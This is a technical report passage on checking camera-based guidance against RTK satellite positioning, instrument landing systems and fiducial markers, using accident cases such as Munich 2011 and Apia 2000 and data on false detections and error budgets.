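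Fixes are intermittent under trees. The drones in *ForVis* (2026) kept a reliable fix over a meadow and above the forest but not under the canopy. The researchers could not tell whether the leaves or the mobile data link caused this. On six forest routes recorded on one November day in *FoMo* (2026), between 96 and 100 per cent of positions were fixed, but these were calculated afterwards from the recordings, which doesn't require a live link.

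The best evidence on wrong fixes comes from more than two hours of driving in Austin, Texas, in 2019. Yoder and Humphreys counted a fix as wrong if it was more than 30 cm from the true position.

| Receiver | Share of time fixed | Wrong fixes | 95% of 3D errors below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inertial sensor | 77% | 0.3 to 0.5% | 7 to 9 m |
| Consumer-grade inertial sensor | 96.6% | 0.4% | 16 cm |
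| Industrial-grade inertial sensor | 97.5% | 0.3% | 13 cm |
| Consumer-grade, no recovery from wrong fixes | 97.3% | 10% | 1.2 m |
| Industrial-grade, no recovery from wrong fixes | 99.0% | 24% | 5.9 m |

The acceptance test was set to allow 0.1 per cent wrong fixes, but every version exceeded that rate. The theory behind the test assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but errors caused by signal reflections in cities do not.

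The last row has both the highest fix rate and the most wrong fixes. An inertial sensor predicts each position closely from the one before, so after one wrong fix the next prediction is off by the same amount and the receiver accepts the same error again. To break this cycle, Yoder and Humphreys run a second filter that never fixes. If the phase measurements disagree too much with the main filter over ten rounds, about two seconds, the receiver discards the main filter's position and restarts from the second one. A receiver used in a monitor should have a safeguard like this and should not be chosen by its fix rate.

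Hu and Wu, using data from the same collection, found that a standard RTK program was within a metre of the truth only 46 per cent of the time, and its largest error was 58 m. The best version of their own system was never more than 1.6 m off. It accepted a fix 46 per cent of the time, and 12 of those 1,842 fixes were at least half a metre off. Their system relies on a camera and neural networks, so it isn't an independent reference. *UrbanV2X* (2025) found typical (root-mean-square) RTK errors of 12 to 19 m in Hong Kong.

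After an interruption, a multi-frequency receiver with a base station within about 10 km can usually regain its fix at once if enough clear signals return, but in a city they may not. Yoder and Humphreys say that their earlier receiver, which had no inertial sensor, left gaps of up to 90 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would cover 450 m in that time.

### The base station and the link

RTK needs a base station, which an ordinary receiver does not. The receiver calculates its position relative to the base, so if someone enters the base's coordinates half a metre too far east, the RTK position of every vehicle on the site will also be half a metre too far east. This error does not appear in the residuals, but engineers can catch it by placing another receiver at a separately surveyed point and checking whether its RTK position matches the surveyed one.

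Corrections usually travel by mobile internet or local radio. Zhang and colleagues point out that a bridge can block satellite and mobile signals at the same time. They also cite a survey on inland waters in which weak mobile coverage left the receiver in a less accurate mode 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The robot in *WetExplorer* (2025) avoids the mobile network by using its own base station and a 2.4 GHz radio.

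Late corrections are a subtler fault. The satellite clocks and the atmosphere change after the base takes its measurements, so the corrections become less accurate with age. If the error grows by 1 mm per second, a correction 30 seconds old adds 3 cm, about a sixth of a wavelength. Psychas, Khodabandeh and Teunissen (2025), in *On the intricacies of multi-epoch filtered PPP-RTK corrections*, find that this delay affects both the position and the confidence a receiver reports. The monitor should therefore check the age of the corrections itself.

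### The storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024 the strongest geomagnetic storm in 20 years reached the American Midwest during corn planting. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of electrons above the region jumped from fewer than 10 standard units to more than 60. Satellite guidance was unreliable or absent for hours.

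Each of those units delays the main GPS signal by about 16 cm. If the signals reaching the base station and the tractor pass through the same electrons, the delay cancels. But the storm concentrated the electrons in narrow columns, and a difference of one unit between the two paths leaves an error of almost one wavelength. The storm also made the signals flicker, so receivers lost track of them and had to search for the whole numbers again.

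Dahl, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, heard from farmers in North Dakota during the storm. He told FOX 13 News that tractors that should have been accurate to a centimetre were 10 feet (3 m) off, and that some drove in circles (*Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops*). A chain of John Deere dealers advised customers to turn RTK off and use corrections from Deere's satellite service, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Geomagnetic Storms Affect GPS Signals*. The chain also warned that rows planted during the storm would not match the stored guidance lines (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

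The scale of the damage is less certain. Griffin and colleagues estimate that 12 states lost between $70 million and $1.7 billion of corn, depending on how many farms they assume were affected. A lender quoted in AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline* knew only of scattered delays. Griffin and colleagues also mark 10 October on their chart of 2024 geomagnetic activity, but their loss estimates cover only the May storm. They warned that signals could degrade again during planting in 2025 and 2026.

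A storm like this affects many satellites and every vehicle in the region at once, so tests for one or two faulty satellites offer little protection. The storm does not affect a camera, but with a 2.2 m threshold, a monitor relying on an RTK position 3 m off would usually flag a healthy camera as faulty. Operators can use official storm warnings to stop relying on RTK before that happens.

### Where to use it, and what to do when the fix is lost

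RTK works well for monitoring on farms, in yards, on test tracks and around drone pads, where the sky is open, the operator can install and check a base station on site, and vehicles can usually stop without causing a new danger. Airfields have most of these advantages, except close to terminal buildings. On city streets, even the better results above include far too many wrong fixes to treat the receiver's centimetre figure as a bound on its error.

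*An RTK-SLAM Dataset for Absolute Accuracy Evaluation in GNSS-Degraded Environments* (2026) describes how a receiver that loses its fix falls back first to float, then to ordinary code corrections and finally to an uncorrected position. The monitor should recalculate its limits at each step. The table treats the field robot's accuracies as standard deviations and keeps the earlier false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

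| Receiver mode | Threshold, camera scatter 0.5 m | Threshold, camera scatter 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.21 m | 0.45 m |
| Float | 2.25 m | 0.60 m |
| No RTK corrections | 7.10 m | 6.76 m |

In an open field, then, a drop from fixed to float is no reason to brake. Losing the corrections altogether is far more serious. But float mode does not guarantee 9 cm. In a city a float position can be metres off, so the monitor has to use the current protection level rather than the mode. In the earlier taxiing budget with a 2-second time to alert, 6.1 m remained for the aircraft's offset and the protection level together. A protection level of 0.1 m allows an offset of 6.0 m, and one of 1 m allows 5.1 m. A protection level of 10 m exceeds the 6.1 m available, so the monitor has to treat the reference as unavailable.

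Float positions also need monitoring over time, because the receiver carries its estimates of the unknown numbers, and any errors in them, from one moment to the next. A reflection off a building can therefore keep distorting the position after the vehicle has passed. *Effect of biases in integrity monitoring for RTK positioning* includes these carried-over errors in its protection level.

A monitor needs to handle regaining a fix as carefully as losing one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a research vessel's position jumped by more than a metre as it came out from under a bridge in two of three crossings, probably because the receiver corrected all its accumulated error at once. A monitor can detect such a jump because a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s moves only 25 cm between positions when it receives 20 per second. It should not treat the jump as a camera error, or assume that the new position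 is right, since a wrong fix can also cause a jump. It can keep the wider float limits until the new fix has agreed with the code-based position for some time, preferably while the vehicle is moving, so that the reflections change.

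## Can an instrument landing system check a camera-guided landing?

An instrument landing system (ILS) doesn't use satellites, so the ionospheric storms and false GPS signals that cause errors in satellite positioning don't affect it. Its transmitters are at the runway, where ground equipment checks their signals continuously and switches the transmitters off if the signals drift. An ILS can therefore show that a camera system has picked the wrong runway or badly misjudged the approach. Its main weakness is that other aircraft can distort the signal after it leaves the antenna, sometimes too briefly for the ground equipment to detect.

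### From two tones to an angle

The localizer gives sideways guidance from antennas beyond the far end of the runway. The glide slope gives vertical guidance, usually along a 3-degree path, from antennas beside the runway near the touchdown point. Each transmits a radio carrier whose strength varies at 90 and 150 Hz. For an arriving pilot, the 90 Hz tone is stronger to the left of the centreline and above the glide path, and the 150 Hz tone is stronger to the right and below.

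The receiver measures the depth of each tone, which is the percentage by which the tone varies the carrier's strength. Grenada's *Civil Aviation (Radio Navigational Aids) Regulations* (2025), which turn ICAO's standard into national law, define the difference in depth of modulation (DDM) as the larger percentage minus the smaller, divided by 100. On the localizer's course line, both depths are 20 per cent and the DDM is zero. If the 90 Hz tone has a depth of 22 per cent and the 150 Hz tone 18 per cent, the DDM is 0.04 and the aircraft is left of the line.

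The Flight Safety Foundation's *Erroneous ILS Indications Pose Risk of Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2002) describes ILS guidance as a wide field made of two signals, not the narrow beams pilots often picture. The first signal carries two tones at equal modulation depth. The second strengthens one tone and weakens the other, and fades to nothing along the correct path. If the second signal fails, the receiver detects equal tones and shows the aircraft on the path wherever it is.

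Near the course line, the DDM is proportional to the angle from it, so the same signal error corresponds to a larger sideways distance further from the antennas. Under Sierra Leone's version of the standard, SLCAA's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024), one metre of sideways offset at the runway threshold produces a DDM of 0.00145. Munich's localizer antennas stand 1,000 m beyond the end of a 4,000 m runway, so they are 5 km from the threshold. An aircraft 5 km before the threshold is twice as far from the antennas, so each metre of offset produces half the DDM. The table uses that localizer and a 3-degree glide slope with Category III sensitivity.

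| Effect of a 0.015 DDM error | At the threshold | 5 km before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Localizer | 10.3 m sideways | 20.7 m sideways |
| Glide slope | 0.3 m vertically | 5.7 m vertically |

To compare a camera with an ILS, the monitor converts the camera's position into the DDM that a perfect ILS would produce there. Let the camera put the aircraft *x* metres before the threshold, *y* metres to the side and *h* metres above the runway. Then

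D_loc = 0.00145·L·y/(L + x),

D_gs = 0.0875·(α − θ)/(0.12·θ), where α = arctan(h/(x + G)).

L is the distance from the localizer antennas to the threshold, G is the distance from the threshold to the glide slope antennas, and θ is the glide path angle. The monitor subtracts the measured values and tests the differences. An ILS doesn't measure distance, so an error in the camera's *x* also affects the comparison unless distance-measuring equipment (DME), a separate radio aid, supplies *x*.

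L and G must come from survey data, which can be out of date. Engineers moved Munich's antennas 650 m in 2010, but in October 2011 the official listing of radio aids still gave the old coordinates, according to Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU. With the old value of L, the calculated DDM 5 km before the threshold would be 7 per cent too small, except on the centreline, where it is zero either way.

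### The monitors on the ground

The BFU describes three kinds of localizer monitor. An integral monitor samples the signals in the antennas. A near-field monitor stands a short distance in front of the antennas and detects faulty components. A far-field monitor, required for Categories II and III, stands several kilometres away, often among the approach lights, where it can also detect distortion from the runway's surroundings. When a fault persists, the system switches to a backup transmitter or shuts down. It also shuts down if the monitor fails. Losing the signal raises a warning flag in the cockpit, so an on-board monitor can detect that its reference is missing.

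The permitted errors and delays depend on the category of landing that the ILS supports:

| Requirement | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localizer shift at the threshold that triggers action | 10.5 m | 7.5 m | 6 m |
| Longest transmission of a faulty localizer signal | 10 s | 5 s | 2 s |
| Longest transmission of a faulty glide slope signal | 6 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Chance of false guidance per landing, for each transmitter | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 2 billion |
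| Mean time between interruptions | 1,000 h | 2,000 h | 2,000 h (glide slope), 4,000 h (localizer) |

The localizer and glide slope risks for Category I add up to 2 in 10 million per landing, the same as ICAO's limit for a Category I satellite approach. However, the Flight Safety Foundation describes the Category I probability as a performance objective. SLCAA's rules require the stricter integrity level for Categories II and III, but also define a Level 1 for transmitters whose integrity or continuity nobody has demonstrated. Engineers therefore need to check each transmitter's level as well as its category.

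The delays are long for an aircraft close to the ground. An airliner flying at 68 m/s on a 3-degree path descends 36 m in 10 seconds, which is more than half the 60 m height at which a pilot on a Category I approach must have the runway in sight.

These probabilities also exclude faults on the aircraft, because the FAA's *Order 6750.24E CHG 3* (2020) defines integrity in terms of the probability of not radiating false guidance signals. *Flight below glideslope approaching Sydney Airport* (2024), from Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, describes a Saab 340 that descended below the glide slope in cloud and darkness because of an instrumentation fault its crew didn't know about.

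### How large a camera error can pass?

An ILS receiver doesn't calculate a protection level, so engineers must work from the limits on the signal. Terrain and buildings cause bends in the signal even when the localizer is working properly. Near the threshold, SLCAA allows bends of 0.015 DDM (10.3 m) for Category I and 0.005 DDM (3.4 m) for Category III, at 95 per cent probability. If the bends follow a bell curve, their standard deviations are 5.3 m and 1.8 m.

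With the earlier camera scatter of 0.5 m and false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the alarm threshold is 23 m for Category I and 8.1 m for Category III. If the course has also shifted almost to the monitor's limit in the same direction as the camera error, a camera error of 34 m for Category I or 14 m for Category III would pass about half the tests. The runway at Munich is 60 m wide, with its edges 30 m from the centreline. A localizer that only just meets the Category I limits can't reliably show that a camera is steering an aircraft off that runway, but a Category III localizer can.

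Many localizers are probably more accurate than their limits require, and their owners have to test them regularly on the ground and in flight. Engineers could use those measurements to set a tighter threshold for each runway. Even the loose threshold is enough to catch large errors. If the camera system has lined up with a parallel runway 200 m away, it shows no deviation, but the localizer for the intended runway reads full scale at the runway threshold.

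### Protected areas

Aircraft and vehicles near the antennas reflect the signal and can bend it, so airports define two zones around the antennas. A vehicle or aircraft in the critical area will probably make the signal unacceptable to anyone using the ILS. The sensitive area extends further, and traffic there may make the signal unacceptable for automatic landing. According to the ATSB, designers combine the fixed distortion from buildings with the changing distortion from traffic by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If buildings already cause 0.003 DDM, traffic can add 0.004 before the total reaches the Category III limit of 0.005.

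Large aircraft need larger zones. *ILS Signal Protections* reports simulations and measurements showing that, even in Category I operations, the localizer's critical area for types such as the Boeing 747 and 777 would cover much of the far end of the runway, where aircraft turn off after landing.

Controllers don't always have to keep the zones clear. ICAO guidance quoted by the BFU calls for protecting the critical area when the cloud base is below 250 m or visibility is below 3,000 m, and both zones when the cloud base is below 60 m or visibility along the runway is below 600 m. An ILS is therefore best protected in fog, when a camera can see least. A taxiing airliner may pass through the signal in clear weather, when a camera-guided landing is most practical.

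ATSB's *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026) describes a Boeing 767's practice automatic landing at Sydney in September 2025. Two Airbus A380s taxied in front of the glide slope antenna and interfered with its signal. The 767's autopilot pitched the nose down, and the aircraft was about 300 m below the glide slope when the crew levelled out. The crew had told controllers about the practice landing and assumed that this would keep the critical area clear, but the rules did not require that in such good weather. Boeing plans a software update for the 767 in 2027 to address this type of error.

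### Munich, 2011

On 3 November 2011, Singapore Airlines flight 327, a Boeing 777 with 147 passengers, made an automatic landing at Munich. The cloud base was 300 ft (91 m) and visibility was 2 km. The airline's manual recommended an automatic landing in such weather, but conditions were good enough for controllers to use the closer Category I spacing between aircraft. The crew didn't tell the controllers that the landing would be automatic. A smaller jet took off ahead of the 777 from partway along the runway and climbed slowly, so it passed unusually low in front of the localizer antennas.

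| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:09:02 | At about 110 ft, the 777 receives an irregular localizer signal |
| 12:09:10 | At about 30 ft, the signal starts to show a growing deviation to the right, and the 777 begins to roll left |
| 12:09:16 | The left main wheels touch down |
| 12:09:23 | The 777 leaves the left side of the runway |
| 12:09:29 | The departing jet passes over the localizer antennas |
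| 12:09:51 | The 777 stops on the grass on the other side of the runway |

Nobody was hurt. The BFU found that all three localizer receivers on the 777 had recorded identical signals, so comparing them could not reveal the error. The disturbance was also too short for the ground monitors to register a fault. The 777's autopilot has a function to detect interference, discard the bad signal and use inertial data instead, but the aircraft still followed the localizer.

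A camera could have helped. On a 3-degree path, the 777 would have come out of cloud about 1.4 km before the threshold, roughly 14 seconds before the localizer signal became irregular. The camera and the localizer would have agreed at first and then disagreed. At the runway edge, a working camera would have placed the aircraft 30 m left of the centreline. An undisturbed localizer would have shown a deviation of about a third of full scale to the left, but the disturbed signal had led the autopilot to keep steering left.

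If a camera had been steering and the ILS had been the reference, the same disagreement would have occurred, and a monitor designed to treat the ILS as correct would have flagged the camera as faulty. If its fallback was to steer by the localizer, the aircraft would have followed the faulty signal off the runway even though the camera was working. The fallback should therefore be a go-around, which, like braking on a taxiway, relies on neither source.

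The go-around also has to start early enough. The captain seems to have pressed the go-around button just as the left wheels touched, and that contact disabled the automatic go-around. The aircraft touched down only six seconds after the steady deviation began. It banked by at most 3.5 degrees in that time, which could have moved it no more than about 11 m sideways. A state monitor that checks for the runway edge would have reacted too late, and a consistency monitor would have needed a small enough threshold to detect the signal's shift within those six seconds. The ATSB reports that at Sydney in 2015, the crew of a Boeing 787 encountered a localizer disturbance at about 100 ft during an automatic landing and immediately disconnected the autopilot.

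### Apia, 2000

The fault at Apia in Samoa was in the glide slope transmitter. A technician had returned the ILS to service after repairs with a faulty transmitter selected and the automatic monitor bypassed. The signal that creates the difference between the tones was missing, and the bypassed monitor could not shut the transmitter down or switch to the working one. The status indicator in the control tower was also out of order. Crews had received official notices that the glide slope was unmonitored, but not that its signal was wrong.

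On the night of 29 July 2000, Air New Zealand flight 60, a Boeing 767 with 176 people aboard, approached over the sea without moonlight. The autopilot captured the glide slope about one second after the crew armed it. ICAO's *ILS System Failure* (2002), a paper presented by New Zealand, says the aircraft received an "on glide slope" signal everywhere within 40 degrees of the localizer course, with no warning flag. It descended at about 3.5 degrees towards a point well short of the runway.

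The crew discovered the error by comparing distance with height. A third pilot took the DME distance of 7 nautical miles, multiplied it by 300 and subtracted 500 to allow for the beacon's position. The result was 1,600 ft, but the altimeter showed 700 ft. Lights on a nearby island also looked too high. The captain had also noticed the mismatch and began a go-around about 5.5 nautical miles (10 km) from the runway. The aircraft came within 384 ft (117 m) of the ground. Air New Zealand later reproduced the false indication on five test approaches at Auckland.

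At that distance, a 3-degree path would be about 550 m high, so the aircraft was about 430 m too low. A camera system that could measure the aircraft's position from the runway lights would have shown it more than 2 degrees below the path, over three times full-scale deflection. But many vision systems would not have been in use that far out. The runway detector in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* operates within 4 nautical miles of the runway. If the 767 had continued on the same slope, it would have reached sea level about 4.5 nautical miles out, before that detector came into use.

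The same fault is worse when a monitor uses the ILS to check a camera. If a vision error makes the aircraft fly too low, the camera and the faulty ILS both show zero deviation, so the comparison passes however far the aircraft is from the glide path.

The monitor could ignore glide slope indications from outside the required coverage area, which extends 8 degrees on each side of the course. At Apia the "on glide slope" indication appeared about 40 degrees to the side. The monitor could also require the glide slope to show the aircraft below the path before showing it on the path, since aircraft normally approach from below. Neither test detects a signal that fails after capture, so the monitor also needs a height check based on the altimeter and a separate measurement of distance.

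After the Apia investigation, Learmount reported that Boeing's Dave Carbaugh estimated there were about two false "on glide slope" incidents a year. Crews of Boeing 777s and Airbus A320s had experienced similar incidents.

### Checking a learned runway detector

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* proposes a three-way comparison for the company Xwing's autonomous aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in an image, and conventional software uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. Other software tracks the corners from one image to the next.

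The system then discards detections with a confidence score below 0.7. A health monitor tests whether the corners form a plausible runway, whether that runway is the expected one, and whether the position has jumped. The system also compares the result with the ILS and with a position from GPS and inertial sensors. Higher-level software then decides how to use the result.

At Munich, a working camera and a GPS-inertial position would have agreed that the aircraft was moving left, and the localizer would have disagreed with both. At Apia, GPS could have revealed the 430 m height error even with the camera out of range. As in taxiing, these checks require a GPS-inertial estimate that the other sources have not already corrected.

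The design allows the runway detector to fail once in 10,000 approaches, but its sample hazard analysis allows an erroneous aircraft position only once in 10 million. If every detector failure produced an erroneous position, the checks would have to catch all but 1 in 1,000 of them. At the failure rate estimated in the paper's worked example, 5.8 in 1,000, they would have to catch all but 1 in 58,000. The researchers stopped the search that produced this estimate early, to illustrate what to do when a detector fails more often than the design allows. One of their remedies is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

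The architecture is a proposal, and the reported tests cover only the runway detector. The paper gives no threshold for the ILS comparison and no rate of missed errors or false alarms, so the comparison's value as a safety check remains unmeasured.

### Where an ILS is available

An ILS serves one landing direction on one runway. Many smaller airports have none, which is one reason for developing camera guidance. Where transmitters at opposite ends of a runway share frequencies, only one may operate at a time, and both must stay off for at least 20 seconds during a switch. An aircraft that has to land in the other direction can therefore lose its ILS reference for a while.

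The localizer normally reaches 46 km within 10 degrees of the course, though terrain can reduce this to 33 km. The glide slope reaches at least 18.5 km. Category I guidance may end at a height of 30 m and Category II guidance at 15 m. Only Category III guidance continues along the runway, where the localizer can check a camera during the landing roll, but an ILS does not cover taxiways.

If the detector's range is limited to 2 nautical miles, the camera and the ILS overlap for less than a minute before landing. On a Category I approach, that overlap can end when the aircraft descends below 30 m, about four seconds before it reaches the threshold. The monitor then has to use its last valid comparison or another reference.

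Some countries are removing ILS equipment. Switzerland has been replacing it with satellite-based approaches to save money and has already removed it at some airports. *'No trouble in Switzerland, we can get rid of ILS'* (2026), from RNTF, a group that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, cites press reports that Swiss crews encounter false GPS signals every day. The Swiss pilots' union argued for keeping ILS for emergencies, and EASA began giving national authorities the same advice. In September 2026 the government suspended the planned removal at Bern-Belp.

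Without the ILS, the monitor for a camera-guided landing has only the camera and the satellite position to compare. GBAS can improve the satellite position with corrections from a station at the airport, but it still needs satellite signals. If the camera and the satellite position disagree, the monitor can trigger a go-around, but it has no independent radio signal from the runway to show which is wrong.

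## Are fiducial markers independent if a camera reads them?

Fiducial markers read by a camera are only partly independent of a camera-based controller. A marker detector has no training data, so there is no reason to expect it to repeat a neural network's mistakes about an unfamiliar shadow. But if the detector and the network use the same camera, they share its lens, exposure, calibration and clock. Fog or dirt on that lens usually makes the marker unreadable, which a monitor can detect. A camera knocked out of alignment is more dangerous, because the marker stays readable while both estimates shift together.

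Even so, markers work in places where the other references don't, such as inside a warehouse.

### From pixels to a pose

AprilTag and ArUco, two widely used marker systems, use black squares containing a grid of black and white cells. In *AprilTag 2*, Wang and Olson describe a detector that first turns the image into pure black and white. It compares each pixel with the midpoint between the brightest and darkest values nearby, so it can cope with uneven light. It then traces the boundaries between black and white regions and fits a quadrilateral to each boundary, rejecting quadrilaterals that fit poorly or have corners far from a right angle.

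Many ordinary objects, such as light switches, also produce quadrilaterals, so the detector has to read the cells inside. In Olson's *AprilTag*, the detector uses the four corners to work out where each cell should appear, then compares the cell's brightness with the marker's black and white border. It checks the resulting bits against a list of valid codes and accepts the nearest code if the number of differing bits, called the Hamming distance, is within a set limit. Finally, it calculates the pose from the corners, the marker's size and the camera's focal length.

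*Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks* (2025) calls such detection "completely explainable". This is fair, and it means engineers can trace every step to a purpose, as DO-178C requires. The paper also argues that false and missed detections normally cannot occur, but measurements contradict this.

### Markers that aren't there

Because the code is digital, engineers can calculate how often a random pattern will pass as a marker. Fiala, in *ARTag, a Fiducial Marker System Using Digital Techniques*, already listed quantifiable error rates among the advantages of an early coded marker. If a family has *M* valid codes of *n* bits, and the detector tolerates up to *k* wrong bits, the probability is

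P = M·[C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose *i* wrong bits out of *n*. The table compares a common AprilTag family, 36h11, with a short one, 16h5. Trying all four orientations of the pattern can raise these chances up to fourfold.

| Wrong bits tolerated | 36 bits, 587 codes | 16 bits, 30 codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 117 million | 1 in 2,200 |
| 1 | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 130 |
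| 2 | 1 in 176,000 | 1 in 16 |

Wang and Olson tested the 36-bit AprilTag family on 421,049 photographs that contained no tags, tolerating up to two wrong bits. The detector found 13.6 million quadrilaterals and misread six of them as markers, or about 1 in 2.3 million. This rate was lower than random bits would produce, partly because the designers had excluded codes with simple patterns, which are common in everyday surroundings.

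That is one false marker per 70,000 photographs. At ten images per second, a vehicle would detect one about every two hours. A monitor that checks for one particular marker can ignore the other 586 codes, so it would get a false match only about once in seven weeks of continuous driving. These figures treat each image as a new scene, but a vehicle parked in front of a pattern that resembles a marker could misread it in every image.

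Short codes produce many more false detections. *TopoTag* (2019) reports 49,321 false detections of 16-bit AprilTags in images without markers. In a test by *ChromaTag* (2017), only 44 per cent of AprilTag's detections were real. Short codes still appeal to drone designers because they allow larger cells in a marker of the same size, which a camera can read from further away. *Recursive ArUco Markers* (Muñoz-Salinas, Romero-Ramirez and Garrido-Jurado, 2026) recommends grids of 4 by 4 or 5 by 5 cells for landing pads. But Olson estimates that using 16 bits instead of 36 extends the range by only 25 per cent, which is too little to justify the extra false detections in a safety monitor.

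Designers may also be tempted to raise the limit on wrong bits to cope with glare. In *Spacecraft Fiducial Marker for Autonomous Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (2026), a limit of three failed at 30 cm, where the marker's satin finish reflected the light, while a limit of five worked throughout. For 36h11, raising the limit from three to five would increase the chance of accepting a random pattern from 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 260.

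### How distance affects accuracy

A marker of side *s* at distance *z* appears *w* = *f*·*s*/*z* pixels wide, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. The detector measures *w* and solves for *z*. If its measurement is wrong by δ pixels, the distance is wrong by

δz ≈ z²·δ/(f·s).

For a 20 cm marker, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a measurement error of 0.2 pixels, the distance error is 0.1 m at 10 m and 0.4 m at 20 m. Doubling the distance quadruples the error. At 20 m the marker is only 10 pixels wide, barely more than one pixel for each of the eight cells across it, so the detector may not be able to read it. A marker one metre wide would reduce the error at 20 m to 0.08 m.

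This error lies along the vehicle's path when the marker is straight ahead and becomes cross-track error when the marker is off to the side.

A low rate of false codes does not show that the position is right. The four corners supply eight image coordinates, and the pose has six unknowns, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for a consistency test like the one in satellite receivers. The test cannot detect corner errors that match some other pose, because they leave no residual. If someone prints the marker 5 per cent too large, a camera 10 m away will seem to be about half a metre closer, and the corners will still fit perfectly.

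### Two poses that fit the same picture

When a flat marker is slightly tilted, its nearer edge looks longer than its farther one. The difference in pixels is about *w*·(*s*/*z*)·sin θ, where θ is the tilt. For the 20 cm marker at 10 m with a tilt of 10 degrees, this is 0.07 pixels, well below the assumed measurement error of 0.2 pixels. The software therefore can't determine which edge is nearer, and a tilt of 10 degrees to the left fits the picture as well as one to the right.

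If a controller calculates the camera's position from the marker's tilt, choosing the wrong one of the two possible tilts puts the camera on the wrong side of the marker's axis. At 10 m, the two possible positions are 3.5 m apart. The pose is least reliable when the camera views the marker head-on, and Wakiuchi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) point out in *quARtet Marker* that this is also the view in which a marker is easiest to detect.

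Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *BlobBoards*, photographed panels of markers 4 to 12 cm wide and compared the results with a motion-capture system. They counted orientation errors above 10 degrees, which they attribute to this ambiguity:

| Distance | AprilTag | ArUco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 3 | 21 |
| 2 m | 27 | 96 |
| 3 m | 94 | 35 |

ArUco's count probably fell at 3 m because it detected fewer markers there. If each system had the same number of chances, about 1 in 10 AprilTag detections and 1 in 6 ArUco detections had the wrong orientation, even though the software always chose the better-fitting pose.

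When both poses fit almost equally well, *Mapping and Localization from Planar Markers* (2016) advises against choosing either. Averaging them doesn't help because the two can be very different, as *Resolving Marker Pose Ambiguity by Robust Rotation Averaging with Clique Constraints* (2019) explains. A monitor could keep both until the vehicle's movement rules one out. It could also take the heading from another sensor and use only the marker's direction and distance.

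Another solution is a marker that isn't flat. Wakiuchi and colleagues arranged four small AprilTags at a tilt of 18 degrees within one 35 mm square, so that any camera sees at least some of them at an angle. Viewed head-on from about 22 cm, a single flat tag gave a mean orientation error of 2.18 degrees, while their three designs gave 0.24 to 0.47 degrees. At 10 m, these errors would shift a calculated sideways position by 0.38 m for the flat tag and 0.04 to 0.08 m for the others. But the marker would have to be about 1.6 m wide to look as large at 10 m as it did in the experiment. All three designs did worse than the flat tag from some oblique angles. The flat tag's error fell once it was tilted by 15 degrees or more, so at close range engineers can instead mount a flat marker at an angle to the approach.

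### What a shared camera hides

The table compares three ways of using markers to check a camera-based controller.

| Possible common cause | Marker read by the same camera | Marker read by a second camera | Magnets or radio tags in the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and learned parameters | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared |
| Dirt on the lens, glare, exposure | Shared | Mostly separate | Not shared |
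| Calibration and mounting | Shared | Separate if engineers calibrate each camera independently | Not shared |
| Frozen or late images | Shared | Separate unless both use one computer or clock | Not shared, though the clock may be |
| Fog, snow cover, darkness | Shared | Shared, unless the camera is close and has its own light | Little effect |

If a knock turns the camera by one degree on its mount, the network's heading and the heading calculated from the markers can both be wrong by one degree. Subtracting one from the other cancels the error, just as it cancels a shared map error. A frozen image is worse, because at 5 m/s the vehicle travels 10 m in two seconds while the network and the detector keep giving the same outdated position. The monitor therefore has to check each image's time stamp and compare the reported movement with a measurement from another sensor, such as one on the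 wheels.

Glare and shadow can hide a marker or, as Wang and Olson note, fall across its edge and shift the detected corners. When Pritts and colleagues covered 10 per cent of each marker, always including part of its border, AprilTag's detection rate fell from 74 to 11 per cent and ArUco's from 58 to 23 per cent. The ArUco markers that remained readable had median errors of 19 degrees and 91 mm, so a valid code did not guarantee an accurate pose.

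Because the detector and the network share a camera, a marker can also test the network's input, even when it is a weak check on position. If the detector reads a marker where the map shows one, the lens is clear, the focus is good and the exposure is adequate, at least in that part of the image.

The independence disappears if engineers replace the conventional detector with a learned one. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (Schroder, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows a good reason to do this for a drone that lands on ArUco markers. In simulation, the detector from the image-processing library OpenCV missed 4.00 per cent of markers, while versions with a neural network missed 2.67 and 2.00 per cent. However, in a real flight test reported in *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023), a learned detector identified a person in a black hoodie as a marker, and no coding formula predicts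 how often such errors will happen.

Liang and colleagues used a search program to create difficult landings at a simulated basketball court. A system with the conventional OpenCV detector collided or missed its 1.5 m marker in 71.5 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for a similar system with a neural network. The program was designed to find failures, so these figures aren't estimates of how often landings fail in normal use.

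### A second camera

A second camera protects against dirt on one lens, but not against bad weather. Suppose each camera is unusable 1 per cent of the time, 0.8 per cent because of dirt on its own lens and 0.2 per cent because of fog. If the network and the marker reader share one camera, both are lost together 1 per cent of the time. With separate cameras, this falls to about 0.21 per cent, nearly all of it because of fog. Replacing the second camera with a magnetic sensor that was also unusable 1 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the figure to 0.01 per cent.

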